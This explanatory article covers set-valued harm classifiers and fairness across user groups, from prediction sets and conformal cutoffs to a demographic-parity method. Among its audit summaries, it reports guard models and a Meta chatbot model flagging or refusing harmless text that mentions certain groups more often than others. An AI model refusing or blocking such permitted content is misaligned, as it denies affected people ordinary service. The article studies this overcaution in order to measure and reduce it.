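# Equal ambiguity across user groups in harmful-content classifiers: what set-valued fair classification can and cannot do

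## What is a prediction set, and when is a harm classifier ambiguous?

Social media platforms and chatbot providers handle far more text than people can read, so they rely on harm classifiers, which are models that score text or other content for harm or misuse. Examples include moderation models that check comments and guard models that screen the messages going into and out of a chatbot. Most harm classifiers give each item one label, but a set-valued classifier may give several. When its scores do not separate two labels clearly enough, it returns both, and the platform must decide what to do with the item. Often a person has to review it, and meanwhile the author waits or loses part of the audience.

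If some groups of users get these double answers more often than others, they also face more of the waiting and restrictions. In *Set to Be Fair*, Cohen, Denis and Hebiri (2025) proposed a way to build set-valued classifiers that satisfy demographic parity, a fairness condition, while keeping the average number of labels within a limit. They tested it on synthetic data and a survey of drug use, not on harmful content. Judging whether it would also make ambiguous answers equally common across groups of users requires distinguishing several terms that are easy to confuse.

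### From a score to an action

Suppose someone comments to a friend, under a video about a television series, "spoil the finale and I will end you". The harm classifier outputs only a score, here 0.55 for "harmful", which leaves 0.45 for "allowed". The platform has chosen to label any comment that scores above a threshold of 0.5 "harmful" and remove it, so its software removes this one.

The choice of threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) uses the standard formula C_fp / (C_fn + C_fp), where C_fp is how bad it is to remove an acceptable post and C_fn is how bad it is to leave a harmful one up. If the two are equal, the threshold is 0.5. A platform that considers a missed harm three times as bad as a wrongful removal should remove everything above 0.25. Meta moved in the other direction in January 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg announced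 that its filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). With a threshold of 0.8, the joke about the finale stays up, even though the post and the model are unchanged.

The formula also assumes that a score of 0.55 means a 55% chance of harm, which is often false. Yadav audited a cheap commercial decision model on 142,658 comments that people had rated for toxicity. When the model's score was 0.97, on average only 49% of raters had called the comment toxic. OpenAI accordingly advises developers to treat its moderation scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic decisions to block. Developers can still let a score trigger an action directly. For example, the sample code in NVIDIA's guide *OpenAI Moderations API* makes a chatbot decline to continue once the violence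 score passes 0.5.

### Four possible answers

A prediction set is the set of labels that a classifier returns for one item. The simplest way to build one is to include every label whose score reaches a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.30, the joke's scores of 0.55 and 0.45 both qualify, so the set contains both labels.

Two labels allow four sets. If the set holds only "harmful", the platform can remove the post, and if it holds only "allowed", the platform can leave it alone. A set with both labels is called ambiguous, as is any prediction set with two or more labels. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) points out that one cannot act on a set directly when the possible actions exclude each other, so somebody has to add a rule. In the toxicity filter from *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo,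 Del Ser and Sanz, 2024), comments with a two-label set go to a human moderator. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* does not describe prediction sets, but it describes a similar practice in which review teams can make the final decision when the technology has low confidence. A platform could also show the post to fewer people until someone has checked it, and a chatbot could refuse to answer.

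The fourth possibility is a set with no label. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, show that even the best possible classifier can produce empty sets. This happens when the operator tolerates many errors, when the classes are easy to tell apart, or when an item is unlike anything in the training data. They offer two repairs. The first gives the item the label that an ordinary single-label classifier would choose. The second gradually lowers the cutoffs until every item has at least one label, which may turn some empty sets into ambiguous ones. A platform might instead send posts with empty sets to review, in which case the person who posted would notice no difference between "both" and "neither".

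Ten invented posts illustrate the remaining terms. Post 7 is the joke about the finale. Five authors belong to group A and five to group B. The true label is the one a careful reviewer would give.

| Post | Author's group | Score for "harmful" | Score for "allowed" | True label | Set at cutoff 0.30 | Set at cutoff 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.02 | 0.98 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
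| 2 | A | 0.05 | 0.95 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 3 | B | 0.10 | 0.90 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 4 | A | 0.15 | 0.85 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 5 | B | 0.25 | 0.75 | harmful | allowed | allowed |
| 6 | B | 0.38 | 0.62 | allowed | both | allowed |
| 7 | B | 0.55 | 0.45 | allowed | both | neither |
| 8 | B | 0.65 | 0.35 | harmful | both | harmful |
| 9 | A | 0.85 | 0.15 | harmful | harmful | harmful |
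| 10 | A | 0.95 | 0.05 | harmful | harmful | harmful |

The definitions, with their values on these posts, are as follows.

| Term | Meaning | Cutoff 0.30 | Cutoff 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity rate | share of a group's items that receive an ambiguous output | A: 0%, B: 60% | A: 0%, B: 0% |
| Expected size (β) | average number of labels per prediction set | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Inclusion rate | share of items whose set contains a given label | harmful 50%, allowed 80% | harmful 30%, allowed 60% |
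| Coverage | share of items whose set contains the true label | 90% | 80% |
| Risk | share of items whose set lacks the true label (misses) | 10% | 20% |

The inclusion rates in each column add up to the expected size. Sadinle and colleagues note that this is always true, because counting labels post by post or label by label gives the same total. They call the expected size "ambiguity", but it differs from ambiguity as used here, since you cannot tell from an average of 1.3 labels how many sets hold two labels and how many hold none. When two scores add up to one and share a single cutoff, a cutoff below 0.5 can produce "both" but never "neither", and a cutoff above 0.5 does the reverse. Raising the cutoff from 0.30 to 0.60 therefore removes all ambiguous outputs in the example, but it does not help the person who wrote post 7, which now has no label.

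Ambiguity in this sense depends on the classifier and its cutoff, and it may not match what people find hard to judge. In Yadav's audit, the commercial model's uncertainty was almost unrelated to disagreement among human raters (a rank correlation of −0.04), and the model was often most confident about sarcastic or coded comments on which raters split. But in *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) found that the uncertainty of all four language models they tested rose with disagreement among annotators. An ambiguous output also doesn't mean that the classifier's best guess is wrong. When Villate-Castillo and colleagues applied prediction sets to a toxicity model, the model's single best label was wrong for about 41% of the comments with two-label sets, and a moderator would only have confirmed it for the other 59%.

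### Fixing the coverage or fixing the size

So far the cutoffs have come from nowhere. The most common way to choose one is split conformal prediction, which fixes the coverage and lets the size of the sets vary. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the steps. The operator sets aside n labelled items that the model did not see in training (the calibration data) and picks a tolerated error rate α. For each item, the operator computes one minus the score of the true label, a number that is large when the model was badly wrong. The operator then sorts these numbers and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up; call it q. The prediction set for a new item contains every label with a score of at least 1 − q. The chance that it contains the true label is then at least 1 − α, however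 poor the model and whatever the distribution of the data, provided that the calibration data and the new items come from the same distribution. This is a distribution-free guarantee. If the ten posts served as calibration data, a demand for 80% coverage would give q = 0.55 and a cutoff of 0.45, and only the joke would be ambiguous. A demand for 90% would give a cutoff of 0.25 and make posts 5 to 8 ambiguous, which raises the average size from 1.1 to 1.4. (Ten posts are far too few in practice. Angelopoulos and Bates mention 500 as a moderate number.)

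An operator can instead fix the average set size and accept whatever coverage results. To get 1.3 labels per post in the example, the operator pools all twenty scores and keeps the thirteen highest, using a cutoff of 0.30. This step doesn't use the true labels, and *Set-valued classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2021), a survey of such methods, emphasises that unlabelled data are enough to set the cutoff once a model exists. In the survey's experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the cutoff for a target size also stabilised with fewer extra examples than the cutoff for a target error rate. The survey shows that this rule has the lowest error rate of all classifiers with the same average set size, but nothing bounds that rate, so it may still be high.

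For moderation, the choice between fixing the average set size and fixing the coverage matters partly because it affects reviewers' workload. With two labels and no empty sets, an average size of 1.3 means that 30% of posts go to review, so a platform that fixes the size roughly fixes the workload. Fixing the coverage protects against misses, but the review queue grows whenever the content gets harder to judge. Cohen and colleagues chose to limit the size.

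### Several broken rules, or doubt about one label

A list of several labels can mean two different things, which Chzhen and colleagues call a recurrent source of confusion. In multi-label data, an item has several true labels at once, and the label probabilities can add up to more than one. In set-valued classification, each item has exactly one true label, the probabilities add up to one, and a longer list reflects more doubt about which label is correct.

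A post can receive several labels because several categories apply or because it is unclear which one applies. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists thirteen categories for a widely available moderation model, some nested inside others, and the model returns a separate flag and score for each. The category "hate/threatening" covers hateful content that also includes violence or serious harm. A post that threatens to kill the members of a religious group therefore belongs under "hate" and "hate/threatening", and probably under "violence" as well. These labels apply together, so assigning all three does not express uncertainty. A hostile post about "those people" is different if the reader cannot tell whom the author meant. Under OpenAI's definitions, hateful content counts as hate if it targets a protected group and as harassment if it targets an unprotected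 group, such as chess players. The pair "hate, harassment" then expresses uncertainty about which label is correct.

A set-valued method run directly on the thirteen flags would count the death threat as an ambiguous output with three labels, even though every reviewer would agree about it. The threat would then raise the measured ambiguity rate of its author's group and use up part of the size limit. The operator can reasonably avoid this by treating each category as a separate question with two labels, or by reducing everything to one overall decision. The guard model in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) keeps the overall decision separate from the categories by outputting either the word "safe", or the word "unsafe" followed by every category it flagged. Only the choice between "safe" and "unsafe" fits the set-valued framework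 as it stands.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a guard model with a third label, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy in force. To find training examples for this label, the team trained one model that leaned towards "safe" and another that leaned towards "unsafe", and marked the items on which they disagreed. A confident prediction of "controversial" is a set with one label, so it would not count as ambiguous, though a platform may well treat it as if it were. The operator decides whether to handle such content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), and the better choice depends on the benchmark. For the largest version, the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful items found, was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on one set of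 English prompts, and 91.4 and 76.0 on another.

### Three meanings of "user group"

The word "group" can also mean several things. It can refer to characteristics of a text's author, such as gender, ethnicity or age, to the people the text mentions, or to the text's dialect or language. The joke about the finale is in English and its author belongs to various groups, but it mentions no group. A racist post mentions a group that its author probably does not belong to.

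These meanings call for different remedies. OpenAI mostly means the second when it discusses bias in its moderation model. Its developers found that the model tended to classify sentences of the form "[subject] is selfish" as hateful, so they trained it on many such sentences, some with a demographic group as the subject and others with an object such as "black blanket". That may reduce false alarms about texts that mention a minority, but it does not establish that the model's predictions are as certain for texts written by members of that minority as for texts by other people. Support for many languages (119 languages and dialects, in the case of Qwen3Guard) does not establish equal certainty across those languages either. Lai and colleagues study yet another kind of group, the annotators who supply the labels, who are not users in the relevant sense.

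The method of Cohen and colleagues takes the group as an input with each item, and the mathematics works for any of these meanings. But the person who waits for a review or is refused is the item's author, or in a chatbot the person who typed the prompt. Unless qualified, "user group" therefore means the author's group. Dialect can serve as a rough proxy for it, though many people write in more than one dialect.

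A single-label classifier satisfies demographic parity when it assigns each label at the same rate in every group. This does not ensure that ambiguity is equal across groups, as the ten posts show. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels two of five posts "harmful" in group A (posts 9 and 10) and two of five in group B (posts 7 and 8), so parity holds exactly. The share of truly harmful posts is also the same in both groups. But with prediction sets at a cutoff of 0.30, group A receives no ambiguous outputs and group B receives three. Two of those three posts, including the joke, break no rule.

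How this affects authors in group B depends on the platform. If ambiguous posts go to reviewers, their authors have to wait, and some may wait a long time. Meta orders its review queue by severity, how fast a post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules, so a mild post with few readers would probably be reviewed late. If the platform limits distribution in the meantime, a post about a current event may reach its audience after the event has passed. A chatbot usually has no reviewer to consult during a conversation, so an ambiguous output is likely to become a refusal rather than a delayed answer.

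## Are harm classifiers less certain about some groups than others?

In the ten invented posts, every ambiguous output went to an author in group B. It is hard to tell whether real harm classifiers behave this way, because most researchers have counted errors rather than ambiguous outputs. A group can suffer more errors without receiving more ambiguous outputs, since a classifier can be confidently wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper by the developers of a guard model, describes an extreme case. The developers had translated only the harmful training examples for an early version, so non-Latin script alone raised its harm score. The model flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence. A prediction set for that sentence would contain only "harmful", so no reviewer would see it.

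Errors, uncertainty and review rates each need separate evidence. Several audits show that errors are unequal, but mostly between groups mentioned in the texts. There is much less evidence on uncertainty, and the closest study compares groups of annotators. The clearest figures on review rates compare languages, and they come from a model that sorted news articles and tweets by topic or sentiment, not by harm.

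### Unequal errors

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. The services came from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google's sister company Jigsaw, which runs Perspective. The researchers sent about five million queries, using texts from four public datasets that they balanced so that half were hateful, and compared texts about eight groups.

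Error rates varied widely with the kind of text. On HateXplain, a collection of short, often explicit posts, Google's service flagged 76.8% of the acceptable posts and OpenAI's flagged 41.1%. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset whose hateful statements mostly avoid slurs, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the acceptable statements but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, 200 were hateful, but Google's service flagged 385.

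Part of this depends on where each service sets its threshold, so the auditors also used a measure that needs none. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so 50% is guessing. On a dataset of online comments called Civil Comments, OpenAI's service reached 87% for texts about Latino people and 72% for texts about LGBTQIA+ people. Perspective reached 98% and 86%. (For each group, the auditors mixed its texts half and half with texts from the whole dataset.)

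Texts about one group may be harder to classify than texts about another. To control for this, Hartmann and colleagues changed only the identity word in about 35,000 sentences, for example replacing a majority group with a minority. Most minority terms raised the hate score, though often only slightly, and Latino terms usually lowered it. LGBTQIA+ terms raised it in every sample and for every service, by an average of 0.24 for the subgroup "gay".

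An increase of that size can add a label to a prediction set or remove one. With the cutoff of 0.30 from the invented posts, a harmless sentence whose score for "harmful" rises from 0.10 to 0.34 gains a second label and becomes ambiguous. A sentence whose score rises from 0.55 to 0.79 loses the label "harmless", and the platform removes it without review. The same bias could therefore raise or lower a group's ambiguity rate, and an average score difference does not show which happens more often.

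Guard models also flag texts about some groups more than others. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three guard models on English sentences from the web. The comparison between groups used 72,659 sentences that at least one filter for cleaning training data had already flagged. The table gives the percentage of these sentences that each guard model also flagged.

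| Sentences that mention | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Western Europe | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central America | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

These are flag rates, and some of the sentences may have been flagged correctly. The Central American figures need particular caution because a blocklist of sexual terms had matched 99.3% of those sentences. The sample is therefore probably mostly sexual text, and one cannot attribute the whole gap to the mention of a region. But two students who read 500 sentences would have kept 91.3% of those the guard models flagged. This suggests that many of the flags were unnecessary, though it is not an error rate for ordinary traffic, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately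 included many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

The share of Qwen3Guard's answers labeled "controversial" in each group would have been the most useful measure of ambiguity, but the researchers merged that label with "unsafe" before comparing groups.

Chatbots can show a similar pattern without any separate classifier. According to *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latino people. These were its highest rates for any group.

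These figures all concern the people a text mentions, not its author. The two overlap when people write about their own group, for instance when they reclaim a slur or answer an insult. Hartmann and colleagues read a sample of 928 false alarms to find their causes. Reclaimed slurs accounted for up to 10% of a service's false alarms, counter-speech (replies that oppose hate speech) for 6% to 9%, and dialect for 1% to 7%. But these shares depend on how much dialect the datasets contain, so they do not measure how often a service wrongly flags a person who writes in dialect.

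In 2019, Sap and colleagues drew attention to the link between features of African American English and hate-speech labels. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American Language than on White Mainstream English. Reward models judge quality rather than harm, so the result is suggestive at best for moderation.

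In languages other than English, the more common error seems to be missing harmful content. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that several existing guard models flag too few unsafe prompts in these languages. On one multilingual set of toxic prompts, a competing model was right in 94.6% of the cases it flagged but found only 76.7% of the harmful prompts. *HaloGuard 1.0* also reports more misses on translated prompts than on English ones. Both papers present their developers' own models as the remedy, so the comparisons call for some caution. If classifiers are confident when they miss harm, people who write in these languages may even receive fewer ambiguous outputs than people who write in English, while their readers get less protection.

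### Unequal uncertainty

*Are you sure?* (2025) comes closest to measuring unequal uncertainty directly. It used conformal prediction to compare how uncertain moderation models were about content annotated by different groups. Most models were least uncertain about content annotated by men and most uncertain about content annotated by non-white people.

That difference in uncertainty is real, but it is between groups of annotators, not groups of authors. A model may be less certain about the judgements of non-white annotators without being less certain about posts by non-white authors. Inferring one from the other would require knowing who wrote the posts and how the posts rated by one group of annotators differed from those rated by another.

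Lai and colleagues also compared models with groups of annotators. They built a profile from a model's conformal scores in cases where it chose a label that no human annotator had chosen, then checked which annotators had similar profiles. If all groups had been equally close to the model, 25% of each group would have been in the quarter of annotators closest to it. For profiles built on three of the four datasets, about 21% to 22% of men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa were in that quarter, compared with 28% to 29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

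The result was almost identical for all four models, and Lai and colleagues suspect a shared bias in their training text. The similarity may instead come from the method, which reduces each annotator to three numbers, a summary so coarse that it could make different models look alike. The annotators in the comparison also all came from a single dataset. When no annotator agreed with the model, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. Prediction sets built from such scores would often contain only one label, and no annotator would have chosen it.

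### Whose doubt should count?

If people disagree more about whether one group's posts are harmful, perhaps because those posts contain more irony, it may be reasonable for a classifier to be less certain about them and to send more of them to human reviewers. This holds only if the classifier is uncertain about the same posts that people disagree on.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts in HateXplain. For 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test data, they disagreed only over whether the post was "hate speech" or "offensive". A platform that removes both kinds would remove those posts either way, so the choice of labels affects how much human disagreement matters for moderation.

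Yadav's audit of a commercial model gives the defence little support, because the model's uncertainty was almost unrelated to disagreement among raters. The comments came from Civil Comments, and Yadav deliberately included many that raters disagreed about.

Yadav found a simple way to recover part of the missing signal. Besides its main prediction, the model made separate predictions for six aspects of toxicity, such as insults, threats and obscenity. Its uncertainty across those six predictions had a rank correlation of 0.60 with disagreement among raters. On a second dataset, which came from another platform and was labelled for hate speech instead of toxicity, this measure was barely better than chance at finding disputed comments.

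Models built for moderation did better without any such help. On 435 comments that all the models had scored, Yadav tested how well each model's uncertainty identified the disputed ones, again using AUC, where 0.50 is chance. The commercial model reached 0.56, Perspective 0.75 and one version of Detoxify, an open toxicity model, 0.77. Perspective and this version of Detoxify had the advantage of training data from the same corpus as the test comments. Another version of Detoxify, trained on different comments, reached 0.65. Yadav gives no such figure for the five open guard models in the comparison, so they may not share the moderation models' better results.

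Even a model that tracked disagreement well might not send the disputed posts to reviewers, because a platform may have a different aim. In Yadav's main example, the penalty is 5 units for leaving a toxic comment up, 1 for removing an acceptable one and 0.5 for a human review. The share of raters who call a comment toxic serves as a proxy for the probability that it is toxic.

If half of the raters call a comment toxic, removing it has an expected cost of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the same as a review. The platform therefore gains nothing by asking a person, even though disagreement among raters is at its highest. If one rater in six calls the comment toxic, leaving it up (5 × 1/6) and removing it (1 × 5/6) both have an expected cost of about 0.83, so a review saves 0.33. With these costs, a review lowers the expected cost only if between 10% and 50% of raters call the comment toxic.

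Yadav therefore distinguishes human disagreement, which is greatest at 50%, from decision risk, the expected loss from acting automatically, which in this example is greatest at about 17%. When Yadav ranked comments for review by the model's own uncertainty, the overall loss score was 0.504, compared with 0.546 for a random order and 0.417 for the best possible one. Ranking by the six-question measure gave 0.542, hardly better than random. The model's own uncertainty did well partly by luck, because its raw scores were so inflated that a score of 0.5 corresponded to about 24% of raters, which is near 17%.

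This matters for user groups if some groups write more satire, coded language or reclaimed slurs. A platform that reviews the posts people dispute would delay more of these groups' posts. A platform that minimises cost would remove many of the most disputed posts automatically, so these groups might have a low review rate and still be worse off. Yadav did not set out to compare user groups, and the audit contains no evidence on how often either outcome would occur.

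Platforms can also train a model to predict how much annotators would disagree about a comment. Villate-Castillo and colleagues use one neural network to predict both this disagreement and whether the comment is toxic. Conformal prediction turns the toxicity output into a prediction set and the disagreement output into an interval that should contain the true level of disagreement with a chosen probability. Moderators can set the level of disagreement at which they want to see a comment, even if the model is confident about the label. The researchers report that training the two tasks together improved classification, calibration and the review process compared with separate models.

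Two groups can have the same ambiguity rate for the toxicity label and still be treated unequally, because predicted annotator disagreement is a second route to review. If annotators disagree more about one group's posts, more of that group's posts would be queued for review and have to wait.

### How abstaining can widen a gap

Sending uncertain posts to a person is a form of selective classification, in which a model abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold. The aim is for the model to decide only the posts it usually gets right. This can work well on average but help one group much more than another.

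Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 90 of 100 posts in group A and 70 of 100 in group B. The platform sends the 20 posts the classifier is least certain about in each group to reviewers, and the classifier had misclassified 8 of the 20 in each case. It decides the remaining 80 posts in each group automatically, getting 78 right in group A (97.5%) and 58 right in group B (72.5%). Both groups have the same share of posts sent to review, but the gap in the accuracy of automatic decisions has grown from 20 to 25 percentage points, because the classifier was confident in most of its errors on group B.

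*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments on five datasets of images and text in which letting a model abstain could widen the accuracy gaps between groups. On MultiNLI, a model judges how the meanings of two sentences are related. When it decided only the half of the items about which it was most confident, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst group. When a model had to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst-off group fell as the model abstained more.

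In the toxic-comment data, the groups were again groups of texts, defined by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned Christianity. The results were less consistent here. As the model abstained more, accuracy for the worst-off group sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.

To check whether the model's abstentions were at least neutral between groups, Jones and colleagues compared the real classifier with a hypothetical one that made as many right and wrong decisions. The hypothetical classifier drew these decisions at random, regardless of group, from the items the real one had originally got right or wrong. The real classifiers did substantially worse than this for the worst-off groups, and their confidence helped the groups that already had high accuracy.

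Whether abstaining raises or lowers a group's accuracy depends on how its margins are distributed. An item's margin is the model's confidence if its answer is right, and minus that confidence if it is wrong. Abstaining removes the items with margins near zero. If a group's margins spread symmetrically around a positive number, as in a bell curve, a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones lies near zero, so abstaining raises accuracy. If they centre on a negative number, the confident answers are mostly wrong and abstaining lowers accuracy. Jones and colleagues proved this for a broad class of symmetric distributions, with the dividing line at 50% accuracy before any abstention. Real margins are often lopsided, which may explain the mixed results on some of the datasets.

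They proposed training models to reduce the error of the worst-off group instead of the average error. In their tests, this brought the groups' accuracies closer together. Abstaining then generally improved accuracy in every group, although two groups in the toxic-comment data improved only slowly. The training requires group labels and changes the classifier itself, whereas an operator can choose new cutoffs without retraining.

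The experiments also measured how often the models abstained in each group, including on toxic comments, but the paper shows those rates only as curves and leaves their fairness to future work. It focuses mainly on how accurate the models are when they don't abstain.

### Unequal rates of review

Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, report the missing kind of figure for languages. They trained a simple model to sort news articles in 16 languages, most of them African, into seven topics. A second model sorted tweets in 12 African languages by sentiment. They built prediction sets with split conformal prediction and a coverage target of 90%. The system used the label if a set held exactly one, and otherwise sent the text to a person.

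With one threshold for all languages, the news system's average coverage was 90.2%, which met its target. But coverage was only 77.5% for Somali, and when the system labelled a Somali article without human review, it was right 79.5% of the time. It sent 9.5% of Somali articles to a person, not far above the overall rate of 6.6%. Comparing only the review rates would miss the much larger gap in coverage.

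When Vangala and Navya calculated a separate threshold for each language, coverage was between 89.1% and 91.0% in all of them. Automatic labels for Somali were now right 94.4% of the time, but to achieve this, the system had to send 42.9% of Somali articles to a person.

| News articles in | Coverage with one shared threshold | Sent to a person with a separate threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Somali | 77.5% | 42.9% |
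| Tigrinya | 83.7% | 26.4% |
| Swahili | 86.8% | 16.5% |
| chiShona | 93.8% | under 5% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 96.4% | under 8% |
| all languages | 90.2% | 10.1% |

The tweets were harder to classify, and review rates were much higher. With separate thresholds, the system sent 85.1% of Xitsonga tweets and 84.7% of Amharic tweets to a person, compared with 34.6% of Igbo tweets. In both experiments, review rates tended to be higher in languages where the model was less accurate (the rank correlation was −0.70 for news and −0.97 for tweets). Separate thresholds did not always increase the total workload, and for tweets they slightly lowered the overall review rate, from 59.4% to 58.4%.

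Two further languages, Oromo and Tigrinya, were absent from the training data for tweets. With the shared threshold, the system labelled 9.3% of Oromo tweets by itself and was right 33.8% of the time. For Tigrinya, it labelled 16.8% and was right 37.6% of the time. Guessing among three labels would be right about as often. With thresholds calculated for each language, the system sent 96.8% of Oromo tweets and 95.0% of Tigrinya tweets to a person.

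It is uncertain how far this applies to harm classifiers. The models were deliberately chosen to need little compute, and Vangala and Navya expect a stronger one to send fewer texts for human review. The task also matters, since people usually find it easier to agree on whether a text is about sport than on whether it is hateful. The groups are languages, which a platform can identify more easily than an author's gender or ethnicity. But whatever the texts are about, if a model is less accurate for one group and the operator requires the same coverage for every group, that group will probably get more reviews.

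A platform could compare its harm classifier's ambiguity rates across groups more easily than it could audit the classifier's errors. An error audit requires a person to decide the correct labels. The ambiguity rate depends only on the scores, the cutoff and each author's group, so a platform that knows the groups can calculate it without labelling any posts.

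## How does set-valued classification with demographic parity and a size limit work?

A platform that finds unequal ambiguity rates can try to correct them by changing the cutoffs instead of retraining its harm classifier. Cohen and colleagues keep the classifier's scores and choose a separate cutoff for each label in each group, so two labels and two groups require four cutoffs instead of one.

The method combines two earlier results by some of the same researchers. In *Confidence sets with expected sizes for Multiclass Classification*, Denis and Hebiri (2016) identified the prediction sets that miss the fewest true labels at a given average size. In *Fairness guarantees in multi-class classification with demographic parity*, Denis, Elie and colleagues (2024) found the most accurate single-label classifier that satisfies demographic parity. Cohen and colleagues presented the combined method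 in May 2026 at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics. The published abstract matches that of the October 2025 preprint, which contains the full proofs and experiments.

Cohen and colleagues overstate their novelty when they write that nobody had yet explored set-valued prediction from the fairness perspective. A few months earlier, *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (2025) had adapted demographic parity to prediction sets in much the same way, by comparing how often each group's sets contain a label. Because it starts from conformal prediction, that method protects coverage and lets set size vary. It searches for one threshold at which the gap between groups falls below a chosen tolerance. *FedCF* (2025), which extends the method to data held by several parties, notes that a stricter tolerance makes the average set larger. For two labels, *Classification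 with abstention but without disparities* (2021) had already combined a fairness condition with a limit on how often a classifier may abstain. Cohen and colleagues add a formula for the lowest-risk classifier under exact parity and a fixed average set size, for any number of labels.

### The problem

Let x stand for an item's content, s for its author's group and k for one of the K possible labels. The classifier, written Γ, takes x and s and returns the prediction set Γ(x, s). Cohen and colleagues look for the Γ with the lowest risk,

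P(Y ∉ Γ(X, S)),

where Y is the true label. The expected size may not exceed β, and every label must have the same inclusion rate in each group as it has overall:

P(k ∈ Γ(X, s) | S = s) = P(k ∈ Γ(X, S)) for every label k and every group s.

For a harm classifier with two labels, demographic parity means that each label, "harmful" or "allowed", appears in the same share of group A's sets as of group B's. A set with both labels counts towards both shares. The condition does not include the ambiguity rate, so whether it also makes that rate equal across groups is a separate question.

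Cohen and colleagues define a classifier's unfairness as the largest difference in inclusion rate between any two groups for any label. It is 0 under exact parity and 1 if some label appears in every set for one group and in no set for another.

Denis and colleagues let the operator tolerate unfairness up to a chosen level ε. Cohen and colleagues require exact parity because they think people choose such tolerances arbitrarily and struggle to interpret them, whereas an average number of labels has a plain meaning. β does have a plain meaning, but that doesn't tell an operator which value to pick, so the choice of β is also somewhat arbitrary.

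### From the problem to the cutoffs

Let p_k(x, s) be the probability that an item with content x from group s has the true label k. Adding label k to the item's set lowers the chance of a miss by p_k(x, s) and increases the set's size by one. Without the parity constraint, the best use of a limited size is therefore to keep the most probable labels across all items. This is why the single pooled cutoff has the lowest risk for its average size, as Denis and Hebiri proved.

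Returning the same number of labels for every item is worse than using a single cutoff, because easy items get labels they don't need. In a simulation with ten classes and an average of two labels per item, Denis and Hebiri found a risk of 0.05 with the single cutoff and 0.09 when every set held exactly the two most probable labels.

Parity complicates this because a label in group A's sets must now be matched in group B's. The standard tool for such problems is a Lagrangian, which adds to the quantity one wants to minimise a penalty for each broken condition. Here it is

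L = R(Γ) + λ · (E|Γ(X, S)| − β) + Σ_k Σ_s α_{k,s} · [P(k ∈ Γ | S = s) − P(k ∈ Γ)].

R(Γ) is the risk, λ ≥ 0 is the penalty for each unit of size above β, and each α_{k,s} is a penalty or reward for a difference between group s's inclusion rate for label k and the overall rate.

Let π_s be group s's share of all items. The overall inclusion rate is the average of the group rates, with each group weighted by its share. One can therefore rewrite the last sum as Σ_k Σ_s γ_{k,s} · P(k ∈ Γ | S = s), where γ_{k,s} equals α_{k,s} minus π_s times the sum of label k's α values. For each label, the γ values add up to zero across groups. The risk is one minus the average probability of the labels that the sets contain, so everything fits under one sum:

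L = 1 − λβ − Σ_k Σ_s E[ 1{k ∈ Γ(X, s)} · (π_s · (p_k(X, s) − λ) − γ_{k,s}) | S = s ].

The symbol 1{…} is 1 if the set contains label k and 0 if not. Each label of each item now has its own term, so one can decide on it without looking at the others. L is smallest if the classifier includes a label exactly when the expression in round brackets is not negative. Dividing by π_s and rearranging gives the rule

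p_k(x, s) ≥ λ + γ_{k,s} / π_s.

It remains to find λ and the γ values. With the rule inserted, the search for the right penalties becomes the problem of minimising

H(λ, γ) = Σ_k Σ_s E[ max(0, π_s · (p_k(X, s) − λ) − γ_{k,s}) | S = s ] + λβ.

At the minimum of H, the slope with respect to λ is zero, which happens exactly when the expected size equals β. The slopes with respect to the γ values are also zero, which makes the inclusion rates equal across groups. The resulting classifier has the lowest risk of any classifier that satisfies both conditions. Any other such classifier has no parity penalty and a size penalty of zero or less, so its risk is at least its L. The resulting classifier minimises L, and its L equals its risk, so its risk is no higher than the other classifier's.

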